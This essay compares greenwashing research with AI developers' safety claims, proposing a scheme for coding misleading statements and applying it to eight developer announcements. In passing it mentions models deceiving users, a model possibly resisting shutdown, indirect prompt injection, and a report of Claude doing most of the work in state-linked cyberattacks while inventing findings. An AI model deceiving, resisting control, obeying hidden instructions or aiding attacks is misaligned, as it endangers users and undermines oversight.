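# Greenwashing research as a precedent for judging AI safety claims

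## What greenwashing is and why AI safety claims are compared with it

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm or product look better for the environment than it is, whether or not the firm intends to deceive. The word plays on "whitewashing" and covers anything from a wrong figure on an energy label to an advertising campaign built around a polluter's one clean project. Researchers, regulators and campaigners have spent about forty years learning to recognize, measure and punish it. More recently, critics have made a similar charge against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), whose claims about the safety of their models are as hard for customers to check as claims about emissions.

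### The word and its definitions

The word "greenwashing" is usually credited to the environmentalist Jay Westerveld. According to Mongabay-India's *What is greenwashing* (2022), he used it in a 1986 term paper on multiculturalism, recalling a note he had seen at a resort in Fiji. In the note, the resort asked guests to reuse their towels to protect the oceans and reefs. Reusing towels also cut the laundry bill, and Westerveld complained that hotels with such notices often did little else to reduce waste.

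Companies were greenwashing before the term existed. Science News' *50 years ago, corporate greenwashing was well under way* reprints a November 1971 report on a study by the Council on Economic Priorities. The study found that much corporate advertising on environmental themes was irrelevant or even deceptive. A large share of it came from the worst polluters.

Greenwashing has no generally accepted definition. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines it as misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or the environmental benefits of a product. Other writers require a deliberate strategy, so a marketing department that repeats a wrong figure in good faith would not count. Some also apply the word to social issues. A popular rule of thumb is that a firm greenwashes if it spends far more on advertising its green image than on environmental work.

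Whether the towel notice counts as greenwashing depends on which of these definitions is used. A hotelier who sincerely cares about reefs has done nothing wrong if the test is intent, but may still have greenwashed if the test is the impression guests take away. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company meant, which is a good practical reason to judge the impression rather than the intent.

### Why such claims are easy to make

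Economists call a quality a credence attribute if buyers have to take it on trust even after using the product. Shoppers can see a tomato's colour in the shop and judge its taste at dinner, but they cannot learn from the tomato whether its grower polluted a river. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) uses supermarket fruit and vegetables to show that outsiders cannot properly assess a product or the firm behind it, because the social and environmental effects of production are not part of the product. The producer knows far more about these effects, or could find out.

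A company can rewrite its advertising in weeks, while a new furnace or supply chain may take years. This is one reason Delmas and Burbano treat a firm's environmental performance as fixed and ask only what leads a poor performer to describe its performance favorably.

"The Drivers of Greenwashing" (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) classifies firms by their environmental performance (bad or good) and their communication about it (none or positive). Good performers are "vocal green firms" if they advertise their performance and "silent green firms" if they don't. Bad performers are "greenwashing firms" if they communicate positively about their performance and "silent brown firms" if they say nothing. A vocal green firm can therefore become a greenwashing firm without changing its publicity, if its performance gets worse. It can stop greenwashing by improving its performance or, at less expense, by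 ending its positive publicity.

Delmas and Burbano sort the pressures on a "brown" firm into external, organizational and individual drivers, and give regulation the leading role among the external ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. It could act on claims about products and services, but no rule covered what a firm said about its own environmental performance. Customers and investors who prefer green companies add to the temptation to greenwash, as do rivals that have already begun to advertise. Activists discourage greenwashing. Campaigners against floating-net salmon farms targeted the supermarket chain Safeway because it had talked about its good citizenship. They took out a large advertisement in the *New York Times* showing dead seals under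 the heading "Ingredients for Extinction", a play on Safeway's slogan, "Ingredients for Life".

Delmas and Burbano point to causes of greenwashing inside the firm, including bonuses tied to publicity quotas, a self-interested ethical climate, and the slowness of large, old companies, where a chief executive may announce a change long before the organization makes it. They add that marketing staff who seldom speak to the product's developers may overstate its greenness without knowing it.

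The individual drivers of greenwashing are biases in how managers make decisions. Managers decide on a claim without considering what it will take to honour it (narrow framing), make promises now and keep postponing the cost (hyperbolic discounting), and overestimate their chances of success (optimistic bias). As an example of optimistic bias, Delmas and Burbano cite a survey of new entrepreneurs in which a third put their own chance of success at 100 percent, while respondents on average gave a business like theirs a 59 percent chance.

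The framework synthesises earlier work in management, sociology and psychology. It doesn't test the drivers against one another, so its ranking of regulation first is a reasoned judgement. The FTC's case count shows that enforcement was rare, but it doesn't show that this caused the greenwashing. Still, the framework explains how a company can make a misleading claim even when nobody there set out to lie, which is relevant to judging claims by AI companies.

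### Promises kept and promises that work

A firm can mislead through advertising, but also by adopting a respectable policy and ignoring it, or by following the policy faithfully to no effect. Organization theorists call both of these gaps decoupling. Wijen illustrates them with voluntary sustainability standards, which let producers put a label on timber, fish or coffee.

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when a producer joins such a scheme and gains the label and the customers it attracts, but skips the costly changes. Means-ends decoupling, which is harder to spot, occurs when the producer obeys every rule but the forest or fishery is no better off. The research that Wijen reviews does not rule this out. Some studies of sustainability standards found a positive effect, others only a modest one, and others none or even a negative correlation. Scholars had long concentrated on broken promises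 when *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the 2012 paper by Bromley and Powell on which Wijen builds, turned attention to promises that firms keep but that achieve little.

Wijen argues that getting firms to keep their promises can make it more common for those promises to achieve little. The argument is theoretical but hard to dismiss. When outsiders struggle to see what firms do, standard-setters try to stop cheating with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. But the problems a standard is meant to solve are complicated and vary from place to place, so rigid rules fit many cases badly and discourage adopters from thinking about the goal. Wijen thinks standard-setters can soften this trade-off, for instance by writing rules for particular niches, but not remove it.

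An AI developer may promise a safety test and not run it. It may also run the test as promised when the test is a poor measure of the danger, in which case an honest auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

### What AI developers claim

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make safety claims in several places. A safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A system card is the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Product pages and advertisements present the same material more briefly and in a warmer tone, and executives make further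 claims in interviews, essays and testimony to legislatures.

Where a claim appears matters less than what it is about, because the subject determines what evidence could settle it. The wording in this table is invented for illustration.

| Subject of the claim | Typical wording | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "It refuses requests for help with weapons." | Access to the model and enough attempts to find its failures |
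| The testing | "Independent experts tested it before release." | Records of who tested which version, for how long, and what they found |
| The firm's conduct | "We guard our models against theft." | Inspection, internal documents or the testimony of staff |
| The future | "We will not release a more dangerous model without stronger safeguards." | Time, and a copy of the promise as first worded |

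Most of these are credence attributes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year will learn whether it writes decent code, but not whether it would help a determined stranger make a pathogen. She also can't learn from the product how its developer stores the model or how much time the testers had.

Claims about an AI model most resemble greenwashing about products. In one of Delmas and Burbano's examples, ten LG Electronics refrigerator models carried an official energy-efficiency label based on wrong figures. A laboratory can settle a case like that by measuring the energy used. Claims about a developer's conduct are closer to greenwashing about whole firms, such as General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign, which advertised the company's environmental work while the company lobbied against new clean-air requirements. Researchers had done less to classify and count firm-level greenwashing,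 and regulators had done less to restrain it. The record on greenwashing is therefore probably a better guide to developers' claims about their models than to claims about their own conduct.

The grid is also hard to apply to AI safety because calling a firm "brown" requires a measure of its performance. Pollution can at least be measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit of AI safety. A critic can often show that a developer talks a great deal about safety, but then has to argue case by case that its safety falls short of what it says.

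### The same charge under new names

The phrase "ethics washing" came into use in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces it to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge in May of that year. Wagner objected that companies and governments had begun to offer ethics as a soft alternative to law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for an arrangement that shared the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. In this account, which is one critic's view of one panel, she made a general claim about the company's ethics instead of answering for a particular act.

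Wagner also proposed a minimum standard for taking an ethics programme seriously. The organization should involve outsiders early and regularly, provide for independent oversight, explain how it reached its decisions, and justify its choice of values. Its ethics should not replace fundamental rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Most of these conditions can be checked from outside, so they are more useful than guesses about sincerity. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, likewise saw the language of ethics being used to support deregulation, but she used "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies abuse the word.

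The term "machinewashing" reached a wide audience in 2019, when Obradovich and colleagues at MIT's Media Lab used it in the *Boston Globe* to describe publicity campaigns that create an illusion of positive change. Later writers sometimes credit the term to Wagner, whose chapter doesn't contain it.

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI came up with their own term, "safetywashing". The post *Safetywashing*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2022, opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owned. Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on advertising it, although a footnote warns that these figures come from a biased book. The post predicts that as money and attention flow into AI safety, more people will misleadingly present their projects as contributions to it. Its example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate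 every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author acknowledges knowing nothing about the company beyond its website. One commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" among AI ethicists as early as 2018. "Safety-washing" now refers to communication that makes an AI developer or model look safer, or more safety-minded, than it is.

A firm engages in AI washing when it overstates its use of AI or the power of the AI it uses, for example by selling an ordinary rule-based program as "AI-powered". In 2026 journalists also applied the term to employers who blamed AI for layoffs they had made for other reasons. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, bases the comparison with greenwashing on information asymmetry, since outsiders struggle to verify technical claims just as they do environmental ones. She also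 classes empty ethics pledges as AI washing, but AI washing and safety-washing are better kept separate because they cause different harms. Investors misled by AI washing have bought less technology than they thought, while a public misled by safety-washing is exposed to more danger than it thought. Evidence that a system is powerful would therefore clear a firm of AI washing but make a charge of safety-washing more serious.

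### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Business ethicists have compared the causes, goals, practices, examples and outcomes of machinewashing with those of greenwashing. The causes are largely those that Delmas and Burbano identified, and weak and uncertain regulation is again the main one. Companies seek reputation and public acceptance in both cases, but technology firms also want to keep control of their data and of the debate about AI. Both practices involve misleading words and images, omissions, symbolic gestures and quiet lobbying. A technology company may appoint an ethics board much as an oil company might advertise a nature reserve. A good impression may delay or replace legislation, which matters more for AI because the technology is still taking shape.

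This account defines machinewashing as a strategy, which seems a mistake because it excludes false claims made unintentionally, such as when a marketing department never spoke to the engineers. A frontier developer's researchers know the limits of a test, but its publicists may not, so the company can make a false claim unintentionally as easily as any manufacturer can.

The same scholars also listed differences between environmental claims and claims about AI. Campaign groups and government agencies watched environmental claims, but very few watched those about AI. A biased algorithm or a loss of privacy is often invisible, unlike an oil spill. AI systems are opaque even to experts, and a company can alter one with a software update, which may make a true claim about it false. The scholars also observed that AI spread faster than law and custom could adjust, and that it sometimes behaves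 in ways its makers did not plan.

Of these differences, the shortage of watchdogs changed most in 2025 and 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several private organizations now test frontier models, in some cases before release. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Delmas and Burbano thought regulation of this kind was the most important driver, but the FTC's inactive years suggest that rules deter little if nobody enforces them.

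Only some of the harms have become more tangible. Families have gone to court over deaths they blame on chatbots, and those allegations, proved or not, give the public a concrete harm to picture. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address remain hypothetical, so events may never show that a developer has overstated its protection against them.

The opacity of AI models and their constant updating have changed least. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access, and they test the version the developer gives them. Even full access to a model's code would not settle most safety claims, because engineers cannot work out a large model's behaviour by reading its code. They have to test the model, and test it again when the developer updates it.

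## Classifying misleading claims

Anyone who calls a claim misleading has to say how it misleads. A claim may rely on a forged certificate, be impossible to check, or be true but leave out the main problem. A critic needs different evidence to show each fault. Researchers and campaigners have drawn up many lists of such faults, and regulators use similar lists when they count suspect claims.

### The seven sins

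The best-known list comes from TerraChoice, a Canadian environmental marketing firm. For *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007), researchers recorded every environmental claim they saw on products in six large chain stores. They found 1,753 claims on 1,018 products and tested them against guidance from bodies such as the FTC. All but one product failed. The firm grouped the failures by pattern into six "sins", and *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) added fake labels as a seventh.

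| Sin | How the claim misleads | Example | Share of claims, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | It presents a product as green because of one or two good qualities | Recycled paper, with no mention of the mill's emissions | 57% |
| No proof | Shoppers cannot easily find evidence for it | Shampoo "not tested on animals", without certification | 26% |
| Vagueness | Its words are too broad to have a clear meaning | "Chemical-free" insecticide | 11% |
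| Irrelevance | It is true but doesn't help anyone choose | Shaving gel free of CFCs, ozone-destroying gases banned decades earlier | 4% |
| Lesser of two evils | It praises one product in a harmful category | Organic cigarettes | 1% |
| Fibbing | It is false | A plastic detergent container described as recycled paper | Under 1% |
| False labels | It imitates an outside endorsement | Aluminium foil with a seal for the maker's own programme | Added in 2009 |

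Only ten products carried a false claim. A fact-checker checking only for false claims would have cleared about 99 percent of them, which is the best argument for classifying the other ways a claim can mislead.

Nearly all products continued to fail. In 2009 TerraChoice passed 25 of 2,219 North American products. For TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), researchers visited 34 stores and recorded 5,296 products, of which 4.4 percent passed. But the mix of sins changed a great deal. The share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3 percent to 27.4 percent in a single year, which the firm acknowledged was at least partly because it had changed how it defined and applied the sin. The 2010 report also gives two different sets of figures for the rise in fake labels, from 23.3 to 30.9 percent of products on one page and from 26.8 to more than 32 percent on another.

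### What the sins measure

The "no proof" rule tests whether evidence is easy to find, not whether it exists. In 2007 TerraChoice failed a claim if its researchers found no support for it in the store or on the product's website. A claim backed by a sound but unpublished laboratory report would therefore have failed. That is a reasonable standard for shoppers, who can't see unpublished reports, but the resulting figure is weak evidence of how many claims were untrue.

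The hidden trade-off is a more contentious category, because almost any claim about a single quality leaves something out. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, point out that the FTC's guidance lets a firm call a product "formaldehyde free" without describing the rest of its environmental footprint. TerraChoice might count the same claim as a hidden trade-off. One argument for the category is that people read a great deal into narrow claims. In a survey of 3,777 people for the FTC, 27 percent thought a product described only as "green" had no environmental drawbacks. When the label explained that "green" meant recycled material, 31 percent still assumed that the product had other green qualities.

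Outsiders could not recheck the coding because TerraChoice did not name the products in its examples. A reader commenting on the trade site BuildingGreen in December 2007 wanted the products named. By 2010 TerraChoice had two analysts judge each product independently and a project lead settle their disagreements, but it didn't publish how often the analysts disagreed. It sampled only large chains at first, then added small "green" boutiques after criticism. In the boutiques, 0.5 percent of products passed, compared with 5.6 percent in the big stores.

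TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the results. It sold advice on green marketing, and by 2010 it belonged to Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company whose own environmental certifications were on the report's list of legitimate labels. The findings could still be correct, but a firm that sells advice on green marketing should not be the only one to measure how common greenwashing is.

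The same report advised shoppers to keep buying "green" products even if they suspected greenwashing, since most of it was exaggeration rather than falsehood. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a headline that over 95 percent of products had committed a greenwashing "sin". That figure counts an unexplained "eco-friendly" the same as a forged certificate.

### Wider lists and narrower definitions

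TerraChoice looked at packaging, so it missed much of what whole companies do. Lyon and Montgomery reviewed research from several disciplines and used greenwash as an umbrella term for any communication that gives people too good an opinion of an organization's environmental record. They included images, such as a Shell picture of flowers growing out of a smokestack, and membership of voluntary programmes that achieve little. For instance, companies in one US government registry of greenhouse gas emissions reduced their carbon footprints no faster than companies outside it.

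Lyon and Montgomery also borrowed two categories from advertising research that suit technology companies. In an incomplete comparison, a company calls its product "more effective" without saying what it is being compared with. In implied superiority, a company claims that no other product is more effective, which would be true even if none of them worked. Their list also includes means-ends decoupling. Their example is biofuels, which companies adopted to slow global warming, though it is unclear whether biofuels help. They warned that their varieties overlap and that the list was probably incomplete.

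Planet Tracker, a financial think tank, published another list in 2023, with six types:

- Greencrowding is hiding in a group that moves at the pace of its slowest member.
- Greenlighting is drawing attention to one green activity to distract from damaging ones.
- Greenshifting is blaming the customer.
- Greenlabelling is calling something green when it isn't.
- Greenrinsing is changing targets before meeting them.
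- Greenhushing is saying little in order to avoid scrutiny.

Half of these describe conduct over time or within a group, so no coder could find them by reading a single advertisement.

Other classifications sort claims by the speaker's state of mind. Accountancy Europe (2026), which represents European accountants, distinguishes negligent, reckless and intentional greenwashing, and counts unsupported boilerplate written in good faith as negligent. *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) condenses 79 scholarly definitions into six requirements, including that a private company made the claim, that the claim cannot be substantiated, and that the company intended to deceive and to gain a competitive advantage.

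Under the strict definition, which requires intent, TerraChoice's failure rate would fall sharply, because a product's label doesn't show what the company intended. Most of the failures would still count under Lyon and Montgomery's definition. The strict definition suits a formal accusation, where a mistake could ruin a reputation, but is of little use in a survey.

### How regulators count

Consumer authorities estimate how common misleading claims are through sweeps, in which officials check many companies' websites in a short period. The British and Dutch authorities led a sweep of about 500 websites for an international network of consumer agencies, and reported in January 2021 that 40 percent appeared to use tactics that could mislead. Officials looked for vague terms, home-made eco-logos and missing information. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission reviewed 247 businesses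 in selected industries in late 2022 and found that 57 percent made claims that concerned it.

These categories are close to TerraChoice's, as are those in European Union law. According to Spaniol and colleagues, EU rules single out four kinds of claim, listed here with the closest TerraChoice category in parentheses: labels with no certification scheme or public authority behind them (false labels), generic claims without demonstrated excellence (vagueness), claims about a whole product that are true of only a part (the hidden trade-off), and legal requirements presented as special features (irrelevance).

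The figures of 40, 57 and 95 percent measure different things. The officials reported claims that might mislead, which is a reason to investigate, not a finding that anyone broke the law. A percentage also depends on whether it counts claims or businesses. If each claim has a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, then a business that makes *n* claims has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of failing at least once. With *p* at 20 percent, that chance is 20 percent for a business that makes one claim, 67 percent for one that makes five, and 89 percent for one that makes ten. Businesses that make more claims therefore look worse, even if each of their claims is just as reliable.

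Trends are even harder to establish. In 2010, TerraChoice thought greenwashing was declining slightly. A later review by Montgomery, Lyon and Julian Barg, summarized in *Are companies' ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, called it "more virulent than ever". Both could be right, since TerraChoice counted product labels and the later review also considered companies' promises to reach net zero emissions.

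### A scheme for AI safety claims

Seven of the eight categories below come from TerraChoice. The eighth is Lyon and Montgomery's means-ends decoupling, narrowed to what a coder can see in a claim. The examples are invented.

| Category | What the coder asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Does it imply general safety from one kind of safety? | "Our safest model", on the basis of a test for abusive language |
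| No proof | Can readers find the evidence, or a named outsider who has seen it? | "Extensive testing found no serious risks" |
| Vagueness | Could anything show it to be false? | "Safety is in our DNA" |
| Irrelevance | Could every competitor say the same? | "Our chatbot has no access to nuclear weapons" |
| Lesser of two evils | Does it compare the developer with worse ones and ignore the danger they share? | "The responsible choice in the race to superintelligence" |
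| False label | Does it suggest an approval that nobody gave? | "Government-tested", when the agency approved nothing |
| Outright falsehood | Is it untrue? | "Experts tested this version", when they tested an earlier one |
| Means-ends conflation | Does it present an activity as a result? | "A hundred experts attacked the model, so it is safe" |

Coders should record the exact wording and date of a claim, read it together with any document it links to, and judge it on the evidence that was public on that date. They also need a less strict "no proof" rule than TerraChoice's. A shampoo maker has no good reason to hide its test results, but a developer that published everything it learned about a model's knowledge of pathogens might help someone make a pathogen. Coders should therefore accept a named outside tester who has seen the results as proof.

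"Lesser of two evils" is harder to apply to AI safety claims. TerraChoice could apply it to cigarettes because hardly anyone disputes that smoking is harmful, but people disagree about whether anyone should build frontier AI models. A coder who opposes building them at all would put nearly every safety claim in this category, while one who thinks the technology is inevitable would never use it. Researchers should therefore report this category separately and leave it out of any total.

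People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have listed safety-washing tactics on internet forums. A company might adopt whichever approach to safety is most convenient, say "safety" when it means that its model isn't biased or hateful, publicize a safety team that has little power, or encourage people to think that worries about AI are crazy. The first tactic may show up as means-ends conflation, and the second may show up as vagueness or a hidden trade-off. Publicizing a powerless team is decoupling, which a coder can't detect in the company's words because the announcement may be accurate. Ridiculing critics isn't a safety claim. The eight categories are better than the forum list for judging a sentence but worse for investigating a company.

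### Eight statements from developers

The statements below come from five developers. They were chosen to try out the categories, so the results don't measure how often the industry misleads.

| Date | Statement | Code | Where coders might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | Google called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" | Hidden trade-off | Google did explain which protection had improved |
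| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic placed stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them | Pass | Little room |
| 30 July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence would raise safety concerns and that the company would need to be rigorous about them | Vagueness | Little room |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI reported that its models' rate of deception had fallen from 4.8 percent of answers to 2.1 percent with GPT-5 | Pass | Outsiders cannot repeat the test |
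| 20 August 2025 | xAI's safety framework set a maximum rate of lying on an honesty test as its standard for the risk of losing control of a model | Means-ends conflation | Little room |
| 14 October 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company had mitigated serious mental health issues and could "safely relax the restrictions" on ChatGPT | No proof | Evidence followed two weeks later |
| 7 January 2026 | OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians had helped it with ChatGPT Health | Means-ends conflation | OpenAI also tests its models' answers on health |
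| January 2026 | Anthropic's constitution for Claude argued that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, rather than leave it to others | Lesser of two evils | It depends on whether powerful AI is coming anyway |

Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 passes because the company named one specific danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that it had not established whether the model crossed its threshold. A claim that the safeguards work would need its own code.

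Google's "most secure" claim rested largely on better resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. A lenient coder would pass the claim because Google published a technical paper on the defence. A strict coder would object that "most secure" suggests much more than resistance to one type of attack, and that beating one's own earlier models is an easy standard to meet. Lyon and Montgomery would probably call the claim an incomplete comparison.

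xAI's rule is the clearest failure. MASK, the test it used, measures whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI set the acceptable rate of lying at anything below one in two. Even if the threshold had been strict, an honest model might still resist being switched off or act beyond its instructions, so a good score would not show that people could control it. xAI did say that it intended to add other tests. It was also unusually candid about its number, and a vaguer company would have been harder to criticize.

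Altman's post offered no evidence. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its own assessment, which found that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health. A coder working in November might therefore pass the claim, but it fails under the dating rule because users had to decide whether to trust the company when the post appeared. The word "mitigated" is also vague, since it can mean anything from slightly reduced to nearly solved.

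A strict coder would fail seven of the eight statements, all but Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. A lenient one would fail three: Zuckerberg's, xAI's and Altman's. The failure rate for the same statements is therefore 88 percent or 38 percent, depending on the coder. Anyone who publishes a rate for AI companies should have at least two people code each statement separately, and publish how often they agreed and which rules they used.

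### When a warning is also an advertisement

Unlike oil companies, AI developers can boost sales by warning that their products could cause serious harm. A model that could help an attacker break into a bank must be very capable, and customers pay for capability.

The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents the promised benefits as threats.

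In a more recent case, one announcement did both. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. It added that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces they needed to check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. A month earlier David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favour.

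Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to this criticism in October 2025. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. He also argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, since it sells to thousands of them. Developers can also point to researchers who give the same warnings but have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The espionage report also included details that would make poor advertising, such as that Claude sometimes invented its findings.

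Both sides argue about motive, but motive can't settle whether a warning is true, since a company can profit from a warning that everyone should heed. By the definition used here, a warning alone isn't safety-washing, because it makes a model look less safe. A warning that exaggerates what the model can do is closer to AI washing.

A coder can split such statements into separate claims. "Claude did most of the work in this attack" is a claim about capability, which outsiders could check if they had the technical traces. "Claude is crucial for defence" is a claim about benefit and needs its own evidence. The announcement also falsely stated that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was probably innocent, but it made the model look more formidable than it was.

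The environmental lists therefore apply partly to AI safety claims. Coders can use "no proof", "vagueness", "false label" and "outright falsehood" with small changes, but they need an agreed account of what makes a model safe before they can apply "hidden trade-off" or "means-ends conflation" consistently. They should also record warnings of danger separately, because developers can mislead the public by exaggerating dangers as well as by playing them down, and a single score for safety-washing would measure only the playing down.

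## Selective disclosure: what firms publish and what they leave out

Campaigners named the cruise line Royal Caribbean one of the ten worst greenwashers of 2003. The company had cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. The claim contained nothing false, but the company had fitted the equipment to only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry.

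Lyon and Maxwell (2011) argue in *Greenwash* that greenwashing usually means telling the truth but not all of it. They define it as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance while withholding some of the bad, so that the firm looks better than it is. This definition excludes lies, vague slogans and pictures of flowers, so it doesn't cover everything people call greenwashing, but it is precise enough to model and measure.

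### Reported cuts and actual emissions

From 1995, American companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry at the US Department of Energy. Through the 2004 reporting year, 417 organizations did so, according to the department's *guidelines for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting* (2006). In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared companies' reported cuts with their emissions. They chose electric utilities, which also had to give a federal energy regulator detailed figures on the fuel they burned. Anyone with those figures could estimate a utility's emissions without relying on its registry report.

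*Power companies turn on the greenwash* (University of Michigan, 2007) describes an early version of the study, which covered 550 reports over eight years. In 323 of them, or 59 percent, the utility's emissions had risen. According to Lyon and Maxwell's summary of the later version, utilities in the registry reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that stayed out cut their emissions.

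Lyon said the companies were not lying. The rules let them report on single projects instead of the whole company, so a utility could cut emissions by 100,000 tonnes at one plant, raise them by 300,000 at another and report only the cut. Companies could also choose the baseline for measuring the cut, including any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years or a hypothetical figure.

The comparison shows that a reader who trusted the reports would often have got the direction of change wrong. It doesn't show that joining the registry made utilities dirtier, because participants were larger and faced growing demand for electricity, which would have pushed up their emissions anyway. Participants were also more likely to operate in states with many members of environmental groups, which suggests that public pressure led them to publish something. The loose rules let them choose what to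 publish. In later work described in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Lyon found that growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash.

The department rewrote its rules in 2006 and required participants to report reductions for the whole company. Based on their 2007 results, Kim and Lyon thought that only mandatory reporting to a common standard would solve the problem. But in 2025 the department proposed to rescind its rules on reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, written on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group.

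### Why the threat of exposure can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell built an economic model of how firms would respond if they were checked more often and punished for hiding bad news. They found that this reduces greenwashing, but that some firms respond by publishing nothing.

In the model, a firm has two activities, and each turns out to be a success or a failure for the environment. Everyone knows the chance of success, *r*. The firm's manager has a chance *θ* of learning each result before the public does. She can publish a result or withhold it, but she can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever she publishes. Investors then value the firm, allowing for the possibility that she is hiding something. If she publishes a success and hides a failure she knows about, an activist may find out and start a campaign that costs the firm money. The expected penalty is the chance of this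 multiplied by the cost.

A manager's choice about what to disclose is easy in most situations. If she knows only of successes, she publishes them, and if she knows only of failures, she keeps quiet. The choice is difficult when she knows of one success and one failure.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the manager has an even chance of learning each result. Investors expect one firm to succeed 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent. The table gives each firm's value, calculated from Lyon and Maxwell's equations, when its manager has a mixed record. The last three rows assume an expected penalty of 0.6 for hiding the failure.

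| What the manager publishes | Firm with good prospects (*r* = 0.8) | Firm with poor prospects (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The success only, with no penalty | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| The success only, with the penalty | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 1.27 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, both managers greenwash, because publishing only the success is worth more than the 1.00 they would get for publishing both results. With the penalty, the manager with poor prospects publishes both results, because investors already expected failures and she gains a lot from proving a success, while the manager with good prospects publishes neither.

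If she stays silent, investors value her firm at 1.27 because they can't tell why she is silent. A firm like hers has a 25 percent chance of having no results yet, in which case it is worth 1.6 on average. There is also a 10 percent chance that she knows of a single failure (worth 0.8), a 1 percent chance that she knows of two (worth 0) and an 8 percent chance that she has a mixed record (worth 1). The average of these values, weighted by their likelihood, is 1.27. If she published, investors would no longer give her the benefit of the doubt.

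More generally, when the penalty is high enough that no firm gains by hiding a failure, a firm with a mixed record discloses nothing if *r* is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*). Here *r* is how likely investors think the firm is to succeed, and *θ* is the chance that the firm knows its results. If *θ* is one half, a firm with a mixed record stays silent when investors expect it to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. When the penalty is low, the firms most likely to greenwash are those with a middling *r*, because they can gain from a success and still have a reputation to lose.

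By the same formula, firms would hide less if their managers were more likely to know the results. If the manager's chance of knowing each result rises from 50 to 90 percent, the threshold rises from 67 to 91 percent, and investors become much more suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing. Under the same penalty of 0.6, the firm with good prospects would now publish both results about 81 percent of the time and hide the failure otherwise. Lyon and Maxwell therefore favour policies that get firms to adopt environmental management systems, which track a firm's effects on the environment. Whether or not such a system makes the firm cleaner, a manager who has one can't plausibly claim ignorance, which is also why managers in the model have no incentive to install one.

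The evidence for the model is incomplete. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. Shareholder resolutions also made companies in polluting industries more likely to disclose their climate strategies. Both findings fit the prediction that firms expected to perform badly will say more under pressure, but neither tests the prediction that firms with good prospects will say less. A company can also write twice as much about the environment without being more candid.

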